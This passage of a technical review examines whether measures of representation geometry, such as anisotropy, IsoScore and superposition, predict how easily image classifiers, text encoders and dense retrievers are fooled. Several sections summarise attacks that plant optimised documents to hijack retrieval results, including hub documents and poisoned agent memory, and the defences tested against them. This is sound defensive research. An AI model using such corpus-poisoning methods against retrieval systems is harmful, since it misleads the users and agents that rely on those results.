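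We can now add a narrow spike to the feature beside each point, high enough to reverse the feature's sign but exactly zero at the point itself. The four clean representations, their clusters and the network's scores stay the same, but a step smaller than the spike's width now makes the network misclassify the point. Since the spike can be arbitrarily narrow, two networks with identical clean clusters can have very different safety margins. Ordinary training may never produce such spikes, so clean clusters could still correlate with robustness in practice.

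Kotyan, Vargas and Matsuki (2019) report such a correlation in *Representation Quality Of Neural Networks Links To Adversarial Attacks and Defences*. They train a network on all classes but one, then show it only images of the missing class. A network that has learned general features should describe all these images in similar terms, for example by classifying every panda as part bear and part zebra. The score is the typical distance of the network's output probabilities from their average, so a lower score means a tighter cluster. They repeat this for every class to score the architecture before any attack.

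Kotyan and colleagues found a strong correlation between the scores and the success of several attacks. On CIFAR-10, the scores of eight architectures ranged from 0.43 for a capsule network, which routes information between groups of units, to 0.64 for several standard architectures. But eight architectures is a small sample, and the score can improve without better features. Label smoothing, which trains a network to give less extreme probabilities, lowered the ResNet's score from 0.64 to 0.50. Less extreme probabilities lie closer together regardless of the features, and a network that gave every image the same probabilities would score zero, the best possible score.

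### Measuring how far representations move

Another approach is to attack a network and measure how far its representations move, since clean clusters don't show what happens between them. Ismalej and colleagues did this for their 48 MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers. Three networks had ordinary training, and the other 45 had adversarial training with one of three single-step attacks at one of five budgets, with three random starts for each combination.

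The attacks use the same gradient but scale it differently. The sign attack moves every pixel by ε. The Euclidean attack scales the gradient to a chosen Euclidean length. The peak-scaled attack divides the gradient by its largest entry and multiplies by ε, so only the pixel with the largest gradient moves by the full ε.

For each network, Ismalej and colleagues took the 64-dimensional representations of 1,000 test images before and after an attack and placed them together in a three-dimensional map. They then computed:

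- displacement, which is the average distance between an image's clean and attacked positions, divided by the median distance between pairs of clean images;
- distribution distance, which compares the clean and attacked points as two clouds, by adding the average similarity within each cloud and subtracting twice the average similarity between them;
- neighbour recovery, which is the share of attacked images whose own clean version is among the ten nearest clean points.

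Dividing by the median makes displacement comparable between networks whose representations have different scales, much as dividing by the gradient's length did for the linear classifier.

The networks trained on the peak-scaled attack did best on the usual test, in which each network is tested against the attack it trained on. They lost 4.4, 8.9 and 17.3 points of accuracy at budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, while the networks trained on the sign attack lost 10.5, 18.6 and 32.6 points. But the peak-scaled networks also had the largest displacement of the three defences (0.095, 0.153 and 0.233) and the lowest neighbour recovery (77%, 55% and 30%). Ismalej and colleagues concluded that defences can rank in opposite orders by accuracy and by geometry.

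However, this comparison uses accuracy under each network's own training attack but displacement averaged over all three attacks. Under their own attack, the peak-scaled networks had displacements of 0.033, 0.089 and 0.133. The networks trained on the sign attack had a displacement of 0.206 under that attack at the largest budget. So when each network faces its own attack, the peak-scaled networks also do better on displacement than those trained on the sign attack.

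They look good on both measures because their own attack is weak. At a nominal budget of 8/255, the sign attack changed an image by an average Euclidean distance of 0.67, about four times the 0.16 of the peak-scaled attack. This explains why the sign attack did much more damage to the undefended networks. The table shows a fairer test, in which every network faces the same strong attack, the sign attack at 32/255.

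| Training | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.8% | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| Peak-scaled attack | 19.2% | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| Euclidean attack | 48.5% | 41.2 points | about 0.25 |
| Sign attack | 53.3% | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

Accuracy and displacement now rank the defences in the same order, also at perturbation sizes of 8/255 and 16/255. The choice of attacks caused the apparent contradiction.

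The two measures still differ in degree. Compared with ordinary training, training on the peak-scaled attack cut displacement by 28% but accuracy loss by only 16%. Displacement does not depend on where the decision boundary lies, but a short move near the boundary can change the predicted class when a longer one inside a cluster would not.

Distribution distance has a different limitation, because it compares whole clouds without tracking individual images. If an attack moved each class exactly onto the next, as the second attack of Su and colleagues nearly did, every answer would be wrong but the clean and attacked clouds would look the same. The distance also depends on the attack. At 16/255, a statistical test found no significant difference between the peak-scaled networks' clean and attacked clouds under their own attack (p = 0.22), but it found one under the Euclidean attack (p = 0.003).

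Some of the disruption in the three-dimensional map came from compressing the representations. For the peak-scaled networks under their own attack at 16/255, neighbour recovery was 84% in the map but 100% in the original 64 dimensions.

Even in the original space, these measurements are taken after the attack, so they can't be used to predict its outcome. They might still reveal weaknesses that accuracy misses, such as representations that have moved far but not yet crossed a boundary. Testing this would require checking whether displacement under a weak attack predicts accuracy under a stronger one. The study used only single-step attacks, on small networks trained on 1,000 images.

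### How much information survives an attack

Displacement depends on how one measures distance inside the network. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, replaced distance with mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. If X is a random image and g(X) its representation, the mutual information I(X; g(X)) is high when the representation says a lot about which image produced it. Zhu and colleagues define a representation's vulnerability as the most information that an attack can remove:

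RV = I(X; g(X)) − min I(X′; g(X′)).

The minimum is over all ways of altering the images by at most ε. Multiplying every representation by 10 does not change this quantity, and computing it requires no class labels.

The definition leads to a limit on accuracy. Choosing correctly among C equally common classes takes about log C units of information. If the worst attack leaves only I_worst in the representation, no classifier that reads it can have a robust accuracy above

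(I_worst + log 2) / log C.

For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, log C is 2.30. Zhu and colleagues estimated that I_worst was 1.08 for an adversarially trained DenseNet, which limits robust accuracy to (1.08 + 0.69)/2.30, or 77%. For ordinary networks, I_worst was close to zero and the limit was about 30%. Measured robust accuracy was below these limits, at around 50% for adversarially trained networks and near zero for ordinary ones. CIFAR-10 networks with higher vulnerability also tended to have a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy.

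These limits are less strict than they look. A network rarely gives two different images exactly the same representation, so the true mutual information is usually far larger than the estimates. Zhu and colleagues measured how much information a second neural network extracted. Finding the worst case also requires a gradient attack, so the measure can't replace attacking the model.

Zhu and colleagues trained an encoder, without labels, to keep as much information as possible about images under attack, then trained an ordinary two-layer classifier on its representations. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 14.1%, compared with 0.2% when the encoder had learned only to keep information about clean images. Clean accuracy also rose, from 58.8% to 62.5%.

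When the classifier was also trained adversarially, robust accuracy was 31.5% with the new encoder and 15.1% with the standard one. Adversarial training of the whole network with labels reached 40.5%. Because the classifier and its training were the same in each comparison of the two encoders, the improvement must have come from the representations. But the new encoder learned by resisting attacks, so the experiment doesn't show that a geometric property of clean representations would have predicted the result.

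## Uneven use of embedding space in text encoders

A text encoder has no fixed list of classes, so researchers can't measure class clusters in its embeddings. They measure how evenly the embeddings fill the space instead. Embeddings of unrelated texts often crowd into a few directions or dimensions, which is called anisotropy. An even spread is called isotropy. The same encoder can be anisotropic by one of the two usual measures and isotropic by the other. In the largest comparison so far, only one of these measures predicted which encoders were fragile.

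### Average cosine similarity and IsoScore

Average cosine similarity is the mean cosine of the angle between random pairs of embeddings. It is near 0 when the embeddings point in all directions and near 1 when they lie in a narrow cone.

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, proposed a measure of how evenly variance is spread over the dimensions. It first rotates the axes so that the coordinates are uncorrelated, then takes the variance along each of the n axes, λ₁ to λₙ. Their formula simplifies to

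IsoScore = (k − 1)/(n − 1), where k = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²).

Here k is an effective number of dimensions. If three of nine dimensions have equal variance and the rest have none, k is 3 and the IsoScore is 2/8, or 0.25. The score is 1 when all the variances are equal and 0 when a single dimension has all the variance.

Suppose each embedding is the sum of a vector m of length 3, which is the same for every text, and a random part of length 1, which differs between texts and spreads evenly over many dimensions. The random parts are almost at right angles to m and to each other, so the dot product of two embeddings is about 9. The squared length of each is about 9 + 1 = 10, so their cosine is about 0.9. The embeddings are badly crowded by this measure, but their IsoScore is 1 because it depends on variance, which m doesn't affect. Subtracting m from every embedding would cut the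 average cosine to 0 and leave the IsoScore unchanged.

Average cosine can also indicate an even spread when IsoScore indicates an uneven one. Rudman and colleagues give the example of a cloud of points centred on the origin, with a variance of 75 along one axis and 1 along the other. Its average cosine is 0, but the cloud is nearly a line and its IsoScore is about 0.03.

Large means occur in practice. In the language model GPT-2, Rudman and colleagues found a mean vector with entries ranging from −32 to 198.

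Many recent encoders take an instruction along with the text, such as a request to prepare it for search, and this instruction can change their IsoScore. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, ran 10,000 Wikipedia texts through several encoders with different instructions. The IsoScore of gte-Qwen2, which has 3,584 dimensions, was 0.081 when it encoded the texts as search results and 0.005 when it encoded them for classification. The same model therefore used about 292 effective dimensions with one instruction and about 20 with the other.

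Dividing by n − 1 also lowers the scores of encoders with many dimensions. E5-large, which has 1,024 dimensions, scored 0.198 on the same texts, more than twice gte-Qwen2's score, even though its effective number of dimensions was lower, at about 203. Differences in IsoScore between encoders of different widths are therefore partly due to width.

### Where anisotropy comes from

One cause is a drift of the mean away from the origin, much like the vector m in the example. A language model stores a vector for each token and scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the model's final representation, h. According to *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), researchers first thought these token vectors occupied a narrow cone, then found that they were spread almost evenly around a centre that had moved away from the origin.

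*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) traced this movement to the optimizer. A training step pulls the correct token's vector towards h and pushes the others away from it, in amounts that add up to zero. Under plain gradient descent, the mean of the vectors therefore does not change. Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales each update by the recent size of its gradients. These sizes differ between tokens, so the updates no longer cancel, and all the vectors can drift together.

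The optimizer is unlikely to explain all of the anisotropy. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found anisotropy in language models whose training objectives should have avoided problems with rare tokens, and in transformers trained on data other than text. They concluded that the transformer architecture produces it. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) argues that the syntax of language favours representations with few dimensions, and that some anisotropy may help a model generalize.

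A few outlier dimensions with oversized values can also cause unevenness. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) measured the share of each encoder's total variance that lay in its most variable dimension. That share exceeded 1% in nine of the 19 encoders, which Parupudi called crowded. The split mostly followed the training objective. Plain language models tended to be crowded, while encoders fine-tuned to give similar texts a high cosine tended to be well spread. But E5-Mistral was crowded despite such fine-tuning, and multilingual BERT was well spread without it.

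Outlier dimensions also make cosine similarity a less accurate measure of meaning. On the crowded encoders, replacing cosine with the best of 18 other similarity measures raised the rank correlation with the correct answers by 0.055 on average, compared with 0.001 on the well-spread ones. But it isn't clear that outlier dimensions make a model easier to attack, because they are closely related to the massive activations that Fahradyan and colleagues linked to greater robustness.

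### Why crowding might make search fragile

Crowding brings the similarity scores that a dense retriever uses to rank documents closer together. In the example with the shared vector m, a query and a document whose random parts have a dot product of r have a cosine of (9 + r)/10. Two documents with r = 0.5 and r = 0.4 then score 0.95 and 0.94, and a misspelling that shifted one score by 0.02 could swap them. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes this danger for any space in which similarity scores bunch together, because a small disturbance can then be as large as the differences between documents' scores. This can happen without anisotropy, because the standard deviation of the cosine between well-spread embeddings falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of dimensions.

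Compressed scores alone don't make a ranking fragile, however. Suppose the misspelling lowers r for the first document from 0.5 to 0.3. The documents swap places, but they would also swap without the shared vector, because adding 9 and dividing by 10 never changes the order. Crowding does harm only if the effect of a misspelling doesn't shrink along with the gaps between documents. *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (2023) therefore compares a query's similarity to its misspelled version with its similarity to neighbouring queries, neither of which average cosine similarity measures.

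The argument is stronger for planted documents. In high-dimensional spaces, some vectors, known as hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) explains that an attacker who creates a hub can get one document into the results of many unrelated searches.

A document that points along the shared mean can easily become a hub. In the example, a document pointing along m would have a cosine of 3/√10, or 0.949, with every query, and only documents with r above 0.49 would outrank it. If the embeddings had no shared part and were spread evenly over many dimensions, no single direction would be close to more than a small share of the queries.

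This advantage levels off quickly. If m had length 1, the average cosine would be only 0.5, but a document along m would still outrank everything with r below 0.41. That threshold never exceeds 0.5, however long m becomes. The example gives no reason to expect vulnerability to rise linearly with average cosine. It also assumes the attacker can find text whose embedding points along m, which may be much harder for some encoders than for others.

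### Altered queries and planted documents in eight retrievers

Li and colleagues ran the most detailed test of these ideas, comparing eight dense retrievers. Contriever and BGE-M3 are relatively small encoders. The other six are adapted large language models. Qwen3, Linq and GTE are general-purpose, while ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed specialize in queries that require reasoning.

They altered queries in five ways:

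- misspelling a word, such as "paryt" for "party";
- swapping two words;
- replacing a word with a synonym, sometimes clumsily, as in "arriving out" for "come out";
- paraphrasing the whole query;
- removing the stopwords, so that "where does the donkey talk in the bible" becomes "donkey talk bible".

The queries came from four collections: NQ (questions answered from Wikipedia), MS MARCO (web searches), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several pages) and FiQA (finance). The outcome was the percentage drop in a standard score that rates the top ten results, giving more credit to relevant documents nearer the top.

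On MS MARCO, misspellings lowered Contriever's score by about 42%, DIVER's and ReasonEmbed's by about 27%, and BGE-M3's by about 17%. Qwen3, Linq and GTE lost only 6 to 12%. Losses from synonyms varied much less across models, from 22 to 27%. Paraphrases lowered scores by 13 to 20% on MS MARCO but only about 3% on HotpotQA, perhaps because HotpotQA queries average 17.6 words and MS MARCO queries only 6. A retriever could also be robust to one change and not another. On NQ, Contriever lost about 3% from swapping words, less than several of the language models did.

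These changes were random, not chosen by an attacker to do the most harm, so they measure fragility to everyday errors. A retriever that handles random misspellings might still fail on one chosen to defeat it.

To test a real attack, Li and colleagues optimized documents with full access to the retriever's weights and planted 10 or 50 of them in each of three collections. They measured the attack success rate as the share of new queries for which at least one planted document reached the top 20. The table gives this rate for 50 documents.

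| Retriever | Parameters | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 110 million | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 561 million | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| Linq | 7 billion | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| GTE | 7 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ReasonIR | 8 billion | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| DIVER | 4 billion | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed | 8 billion | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |

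For every pair of retrievers, documents optimized against one worked on the other less than 1% of the time. GTE's perfect record is hard to interpret because its developers haven't published the details of its training, and Li and colleagues used only one method of attack. Some image classifiers looked robust until researchers tried other attacks on them.

### Which measure predicted the damage

Li and colleagues computed the average cosine similarity of 100,000 random pairs of documents from each collection, and the IsoScore of 100,000 documents. Both measurements use only unaltered text, so they could be used to predict adversarial vulnerability. The correlations cover seven retrievers and exclude Contriever, because its dot-product scores increase with a vector's length as well as its alignment with the query.

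Average cosine similarity correlated strongly with several outcomes. On NQ, its correlation was 0.92 with the loss from misspellings and 0.85 with the loss from synonyms. On MS MARCO, the correlations were 0.91 for misspellings, 0.92 for swapped words, 0.97 for synonyms and 0.91 for planted documents. On HotpotQA, the correlations for misspellings (0.75) and synonyms (0.71) were weaker, and neither was clearly significant. The correlation for paraphrases was significant only on HotpotQA, at 0.79.

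IsoScore showed no consistent relationship with losses from altered queries. For planted documents, its correlations were 0.65 on NQ, 0.62 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on MS MARCO. None was significant, and retrievers with more even variance were, if anything, easier to attack, which is the opposite of what one might expect. The average spectral norm of the weights was no better a predictor, and its highest correlation with any outcome was 0.47.

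With only seven models, an observed correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, and an observed correlation of 0.92 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.99. Li and colleagues also computed 54 correlations, relating two measures of isotropy and the spectral norm to six outcomes on three collections. Chance alone would make two or three of them significant. Seven of the 18 correlations for average cosine similarity were significant, which is more than chance would suggest, but only the 0.97 for synonyms on MS MARCO would remain significant after a strict correction for 54 tests.

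These successes are not independent either, because they involve the same models. DIVER, ReasonEmbed and BGE-M3 did badly on MS MARCO both with misspellings and with planted documents. Whatever else these three have in common would produce several high correlations at once.

The result for planted documents on MS MARCO depends almost entirely on these three encoders. Planted documents had success rates between 6 and 10% against them, and below 1% against each of the other four. The correlation of 0.91 therefore shows little more than that the three tended to have a higher average cosine. If average cosine were unrelated to vulnerability, these three would still have the highest values of the seven about once in 35 times. On the other collections, average cosine had no significant correlation with the success of planted documents. Planted documents almost never succeeded against Linq on MS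 MARCO, but they appeared in the results of 43.8% of queries on HotpotQA.

Model size is a possible third factor. Li and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen3 and found that the loss caused by misspellings on NQ fell from 17.4% with 0.6 billion parameters to 10.1% with 8 billion, while the success rate of planted documents on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% to 11.0%. BGE-M3 and DIVER are the two smallest of the seven retrievers. Average cosine similarity might partly reflect size or training. When Li and colleagues lowered it directly in one small model, robustness to altered queries did not consistently improve.

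### Evidence from other encoders

Two other studies found a similar relationship for planted text. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) attacked nine retrievers. Among those that use cosine scoring, E5 was consistently easier to attack than MiniLM, and random pairs of texts had a high cosine in E5 and a low one in MiniLM. Across models, the success of a single planted document tended to rise with average cosine. They proposed that anisotropic encoders are easier to attack because a hub can reach more queries, but left testing causation to future work. *MemPoison* (2026), which studies false entries in AI agents' stored memory, reports the same trend across embedding models.

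This is useful support because the attacks and most of the encoders differ from those of Li and colleagues. But both studies include E5 and MiniLM, so they are not fully independent, and a trend across a handful of models still has the weaknesses described earlier.

Pathak and Sharma provide more mixed evidence from the defender's side. Their method checks how many sample queries a new document would rank highly for before adding it to a collection, and holds the document back if the number is unusual. They tested the method on five encoders, measuring anisotropy as the cosine between each topic's average query embedding and the overall average. The cosine ranged from 0.47 for MiniLM to 0.96 for a version of E5-large.

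At the attack's main setting, the method caught every document planted to dominate a single topic when used with four of the encoders, including bge-large and gte-large. With E5-large, the most anisotropic encoder, it caught only 58%. Anisotropy alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, because gte-large was almost as anisotropic, at 0.95. When the attack was set to put more weight on keeping its documents out of searches on other topics, the method missed 7.5% of them even with bge-large, although they still reached a quarter of the searches on their own topic.

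Crowding can even help the defender. When all topics lie in nearly the same direction, a document that ranks highly for one topic tends to rank highly for the others, so a check across all topics can find it. Pathak and Sharma found that checking each topic separately added nothing, but that a planted document could avoid both checks in a small, isolated topic.

The E5 models also show that how crowded an encoder appears depends on the measure. E5-large appears extremely crowded by Pathak and Sharma's cosine-based measure, but its IsoScore of about 0.20 was higher than those of the three largest encoders Tsukagoshi and Sasano tested, and Parupudi counts it among the well-spread encoders. This resembles the shared-vector example, where the mean is large but the variance is even. If planted documents get their reach from a shared mean, average cosine similarity should predict vulnerability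 better than IsoScore, as it did on MS MARCO. On NQ and HotpotQA, neither measure predicted it reliably.

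## Making embeddings more even: does robustness follow?

Retrievers with a high average cosine similarity tended to perform poorly on altered queries, but a third factor such as model size could explain this correlation. A more direct test is to make a model's embeddings more even and see whether the model becomes harder to fool. The three main ways of making embeddings more even don't all change the same aspect of the geometry.

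### Three ways to change the geometry

The first way is to penalize average cosine similarity during training. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) traces this penalty to work from 2019 that tried to widen the angles between the vectors of different words. For a batch of M representations, the loss becomes

task loss + β · (1/M²) Σ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum has a simpler form. If u is the average of the representations after scaling each to length 1, the penalty is β(‖u‖² − 1/M). Training can therefore minimize it by centring the representations on the origin, without spreading their variance any more evenly.

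Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, observed this in three small language models, BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT. The penalty shifted the mean of the activations, mostly along a single dimension. In models fine-tuned with the penalty to classify film reviews, the last layer still had an IsoScore of only 0.004 to 0.007, equivalent to about four to six effective dimensions out of 768.

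They designed a second method, I-STAR, to act on the variance itself. Its loss is

task loss + β · (1 − IsoScore*).

A positive β pushes the representations towards an even spread and a negative β pushes them away from it. IsoScore* is a version of IsoScore for the small batches used in training, where the original score comes out too low. For example, 700 points from a perfectly even cloud in 768 dimensions would score about 0.48 instead of 1. I-STAR collects the token representations from every layer, computes their covariance matrix Σ_X, and blends it with a covariance matrix Σ_S from a sample of 250,000 tokens:

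Σ = (1 − ζ)Σ_X + ζΣ_S.

The weight of the larger sample is ζ, a number between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues of Σ are the variances used in the IsoScore formula. Without blending, performance fell by as much as 6% in some cases.

The third method removes leading principal components, the directions that carry most of the representations' size. If the rows of a matrix X are the representations of a text's tokens, and v₁ is the unit vector along which those rows have the greatest total squared length, removal replaces X with

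X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ.

If two tokens are at (3, 1) and (3, −1), v₁ is (1, 0). Removing their components along v₁ sets the first coordinate, which they shared, to zero and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). Earlier methods usually removed the same directions from a whole collection of texts. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) found that removing different directions from each cluster of embeddings worked better on ordinary language tasks.

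### A cosine penalty on a retriever

Li and colleagues tried the first method by fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of the Qwen3 retrievers, on MS MARCO with a cosine penalty on the document embeddings. On the finance collection FiQA, average cosine similarity fell from 0.801 to 0.139, while the retrieval score was 35.5 with and without the penalty. The model did not become consistently more robust to the five kinds of altered query.

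The earlier example of embeddings with a shared vector m suggests why. Subtracting m removes the crowding but doesn't change how the documents rank for any query, misspelled or not. If the penalty mainly recentred Qwen3's embeddings, it would have left most rankings unchanged, which would also explain why the retrieval score stayed the same.

Recentring should matter more for planted documents, because it removes the shared direction that could bring one document close to every query. But Li and colleagues don't report testing the penalized model against planted documents. This is the most important gap in the experiment, because *GASLITEing the Retrieval* links anisotropy to planted documents, not to misspelled queries.

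The fine-tuning may also have been too limited to show a benefit. In the same set-up, Li and colleagues converted the model to process text in both directions, as the very robust GTE does, and again found no consistent gain. They suspected that this change needs much more training than MS MARCO provides, and changes to the geometry might too.

### PURE and its results

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, report much better results from the third method. Their module, PURE, sits after the last layer of a language model that classifies texts. It removes the leading component from each text's token representations, then applies a self-attention step with no learned weights, which mixes each token's vector with the others. Averaging the results gives one vector for the classifier. The model is then fine-tuned as usual, without adversarial inputs.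 Wang and colleagues argue that attacks exploit a few dominant directions, so a more isotropic space should have fewer weak spots.

The tests of PURE used three automated attacks from before 2021. TextFooler and PWWS replace important words with similar ones, and TextBugger also changes individual characters. On SST2, a set of film reviews, PURE changed BERT's accuracy as follows.

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | PURE |
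|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| TextFooler | 6.3% | 30.4% |
| TextBugger | 30.4% | 47.2% |
| PWWS | 13.8% | 36.0% |

PURE outperformed nine other defences under TextFooler, the best of which kept 18.1% accuracy. But on MRPC, where the task is to recognize paraphrases, one of the other defences did better than PURE under two of the three attacks.

Wang and colleagues also tried PURE on RoBERTa, DeBERTa, OPT, Qwen2.5 and two embedding models, all with fewer than a billion parameters. The gains were large for BERT and DeBERTa but small for Qwen2.5, whose accuracy on SST2 rose from 5.7% to 9.1% under TextFooler and did not improve under the other two attacks. Removing three components instead of one raised Qwen2.5's accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2%. Removing five improved it little further and lowered clean accuracy to 87.6%, compared with 93.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

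### Did isotropy make PURE robust?

Wang and colleagues report, as evidence of isotropy, that within-sentence similarity rose from 0.592 before the module to 0.895 after it. Ethayarajh (2019) defined this measure in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* as the average cosine between each word's representation and the mean of its sentence. A high value means that the representations of words in a sentence point in similar directions, not that representations are spread evenly over the space.

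Ethayarajh measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between random words from different contexts, and subtracted it from the within-sentence similarity. The subtraction matters because even random words had a cosine similarity of almost 1 in the last layer of GPT-2. Wang and colleagues report both quantities for BERT.

| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Before PURE's module | After PURE's module |
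|---|---|---|---|
| Within-sentence similarity | 0.794 | 0.592 | 0.895 |
| Anisotropy estimate | 0.129 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The rise from 0.592 to 0.895 in the second row is the better evidence for their explanation. It shows that the embeddings of words in the same sentence came to point in similar directions, while those of different sentences pointed in different directions. Fine-tuning with PURE brought the average cosine between random words close to zero, but this average was already low in the ordinary model, and the module itself slightly raised it. A low average cosine also doesn't guarantee evenly spread variance.

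Removing a component is also unlikely to have caused that rise, because it takes away what the tokens share. For example, removing the first component from the tokens (3, 1) and (3, −1) lowers their cosine from 0.8 to −1. The attention step is a more likely cause, since it mixes the tokens' vectors. That mixing could itself weaken an attack by pulling a replaced word's vector towards those of its neighbours.

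Tests of PURE's separate parts support this doubt. The table gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler.

| Version | SST2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Component removal only | 10.3% | 7.8% |
| Attention step only | 16.1% | 12.4% |
| Both, with exact removal | 24.5% | 3.9% |
| Both, with randomized removal | 30.4% | 17.2% |

Removing the leading component alone helped less than the attention step alone on both datasets. The standard version of PURE approximates this component with a fast randomized method. Computing it exactly should make the embeddings at least as even, yet it made the model less robust, and on MRPC the exact version did worse than the attention step alone. Its clean accuracy there was also low (75.8%, against 82.2% for the randomized version), so that model may have trained badly.

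Wang and colleagues suggest that randomness makes attacks harder to craft. These attacks query the model repeatedly to find which words matter, and inconsistent outputs could make the search miss an alteration that would work. Croce and Hein re-tested image classifiers and found that some defences had only hampered the original attacks. Until someone tests PURE with attacks designed to cope with its randomness, it is unclear how much of its robustness is real, and isotropy explains at most part of it.

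### Evenness can cost accuracy

Making representations more even can also harm a model's ordinary performance. Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned their three models on nine language tasks with I-STAR at several strengths. Performance tended to fall as isotropy rose, and the best setting always had a negative β, which makes the representations less even. At that setting, I-STAR beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 comparisons. The gain was below one point in all but three of these, and some of it may come from tuning I-STAR's extra settings.

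Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) offer an explanation in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*. A linear classifier works best when representations of the same class lie close together and far from those of other classes. The paper argues that isotropy requires large distances between all pairs of points, even within a class, so a space can't have both well-defined clusters and a perfectly even spread.

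Mickus and colleagues tested this by training embeddings directly with a linear classifier on four tasks. During training, the clusters became tighter and IsoScore fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. Any two quantities that move steadily during training will correlate strongly, so these correlations are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its strength. The experiment also used only training data, and they leave open whether the argument extends to deep nonlinear classifiers.

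Tightly clustered classes can still have a high IsoScore, because IsoScore measures how evenly variance is spread across dimensions, not the distances between points. If three classes collapse to the corners of an equilateral triangle in a plane, the clusters are perfect, but the variance is the same in both dimensions, so the IsoScore is 1. Tight clustering and a high IsoScore conflict when there are far fewer classes than dimensions, as is usual. Ten fully collapsed classes can fill at most nine dimensions, which limits the IsoScore to about 0.01 in a 768-dimensional space.

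Ranking tasks depend less on tight clusters. Tsukagoshi and Sasano cite earlier work in which greater isotropy improved search and similarity judgements but did not reliably improve clustering. They conclude that the best level of isotropy may depend on the task.

A similar dispute concerns image encoders trained without labels. *LeJEPA* (2025) trains their embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which it presents as provably optimal. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, object that this distribution is optimal only for the worst case over all possible tasks. They also show that LeJEPA's penalty, which tests whether embeddings look Gaussian along random directions, is easy to satisfy without isotropy. They optimized batches of embeddings to pass the test while using only 32 of 64 dimensions, and 90% of the batches passed.

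Das and Chaudhari replaced LeJEPA's penalty with stricter ones. One condition for an isotropic Gaussian is that an embedding's length is independent of its direction. Enforcing this along with the other conditions gave 80.0% accuracy on ImageNet-100, compared with 78.9% for the original penalty. Dropping the independence requirement raised accuracy to 81.0%.

Neither Rudman and Eickhoff nor Mickus and colleagues tested attacks, and the image results also concern ordinary accuracy. Together they show that making representations more even can lower accuracy on clean inputs, but not that uneven representations are more robust. The loss still matters for robustness because the model starts from a lower accuracy when it is attacked.

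### Diagnostics and training targets

A measure is useful as a diagnostic if it varies with robustness among models trained for other reasons. It is harder to use as a training target, because training lowers a penalty in whatever way interferes least with the task, and that change must also affect whatever makes the model fragile. Average cosine similarity seems to fail this condition for altered queries, because recentring the embeddings lowers it without changing how they rank.

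Training on a measure can also make it unreliable as a diagnostic. Based on the correlations across the seven retrievers, lowering Qwen3-0.6B's average cosine from 0.801 to 0.139 should have made it much less sensitive to misspellings, but it didn't. A low average cosine is therefore weak evidence of robustness if the developers penalized high values during training. Li and colleagues recommend treating a high value as a reason to examine a model's training data and objective. To improve robustness, they suggest training directly for the desired behaviour, for example with a loss that brings the embeddings of a query and its paraphrase closer together.

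## Superposition: how overlapping features give an attacker leverage

Average cosine similarity and IsoScore describe a cloud of representations as a whole, without accounting for what its directions mean. But a model's answer depends on movement along particular directions. The overlap between feature directions is a more specific property, and in a classifier's last layer, anyone with the weights can calculate it before any attack.

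### Storing more features than dimensions

Features are in superposition when a layer represents more of them than it has dimensions and later computation can still recover roughly how strong each one is. With more features than dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles to each other. This is often the case in final layers. ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers, and Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096.

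The smallest case is two features in one dimension. Suppose feature A, with strength a, pushes a single activation h up, and feature B, with strength b, pushes it down, so that h = a − b. If only one feature is active at a time, two ReLU units recover both perfectly, because ReLU(h) equals a and ReLU(−h) equals b. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) notes that a purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. But if both features are active, with a = 1 and b = 0.9, then h = 0.1, and the two ReLU units output 0.1 and 0. The units work only because the features are rarely active together in the data, and an attacker has no reason to avoid inputs that activate both.

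With many features, each with a direction v of length 1 and a strength a, projecting the representation h onto the direction of feature j gives

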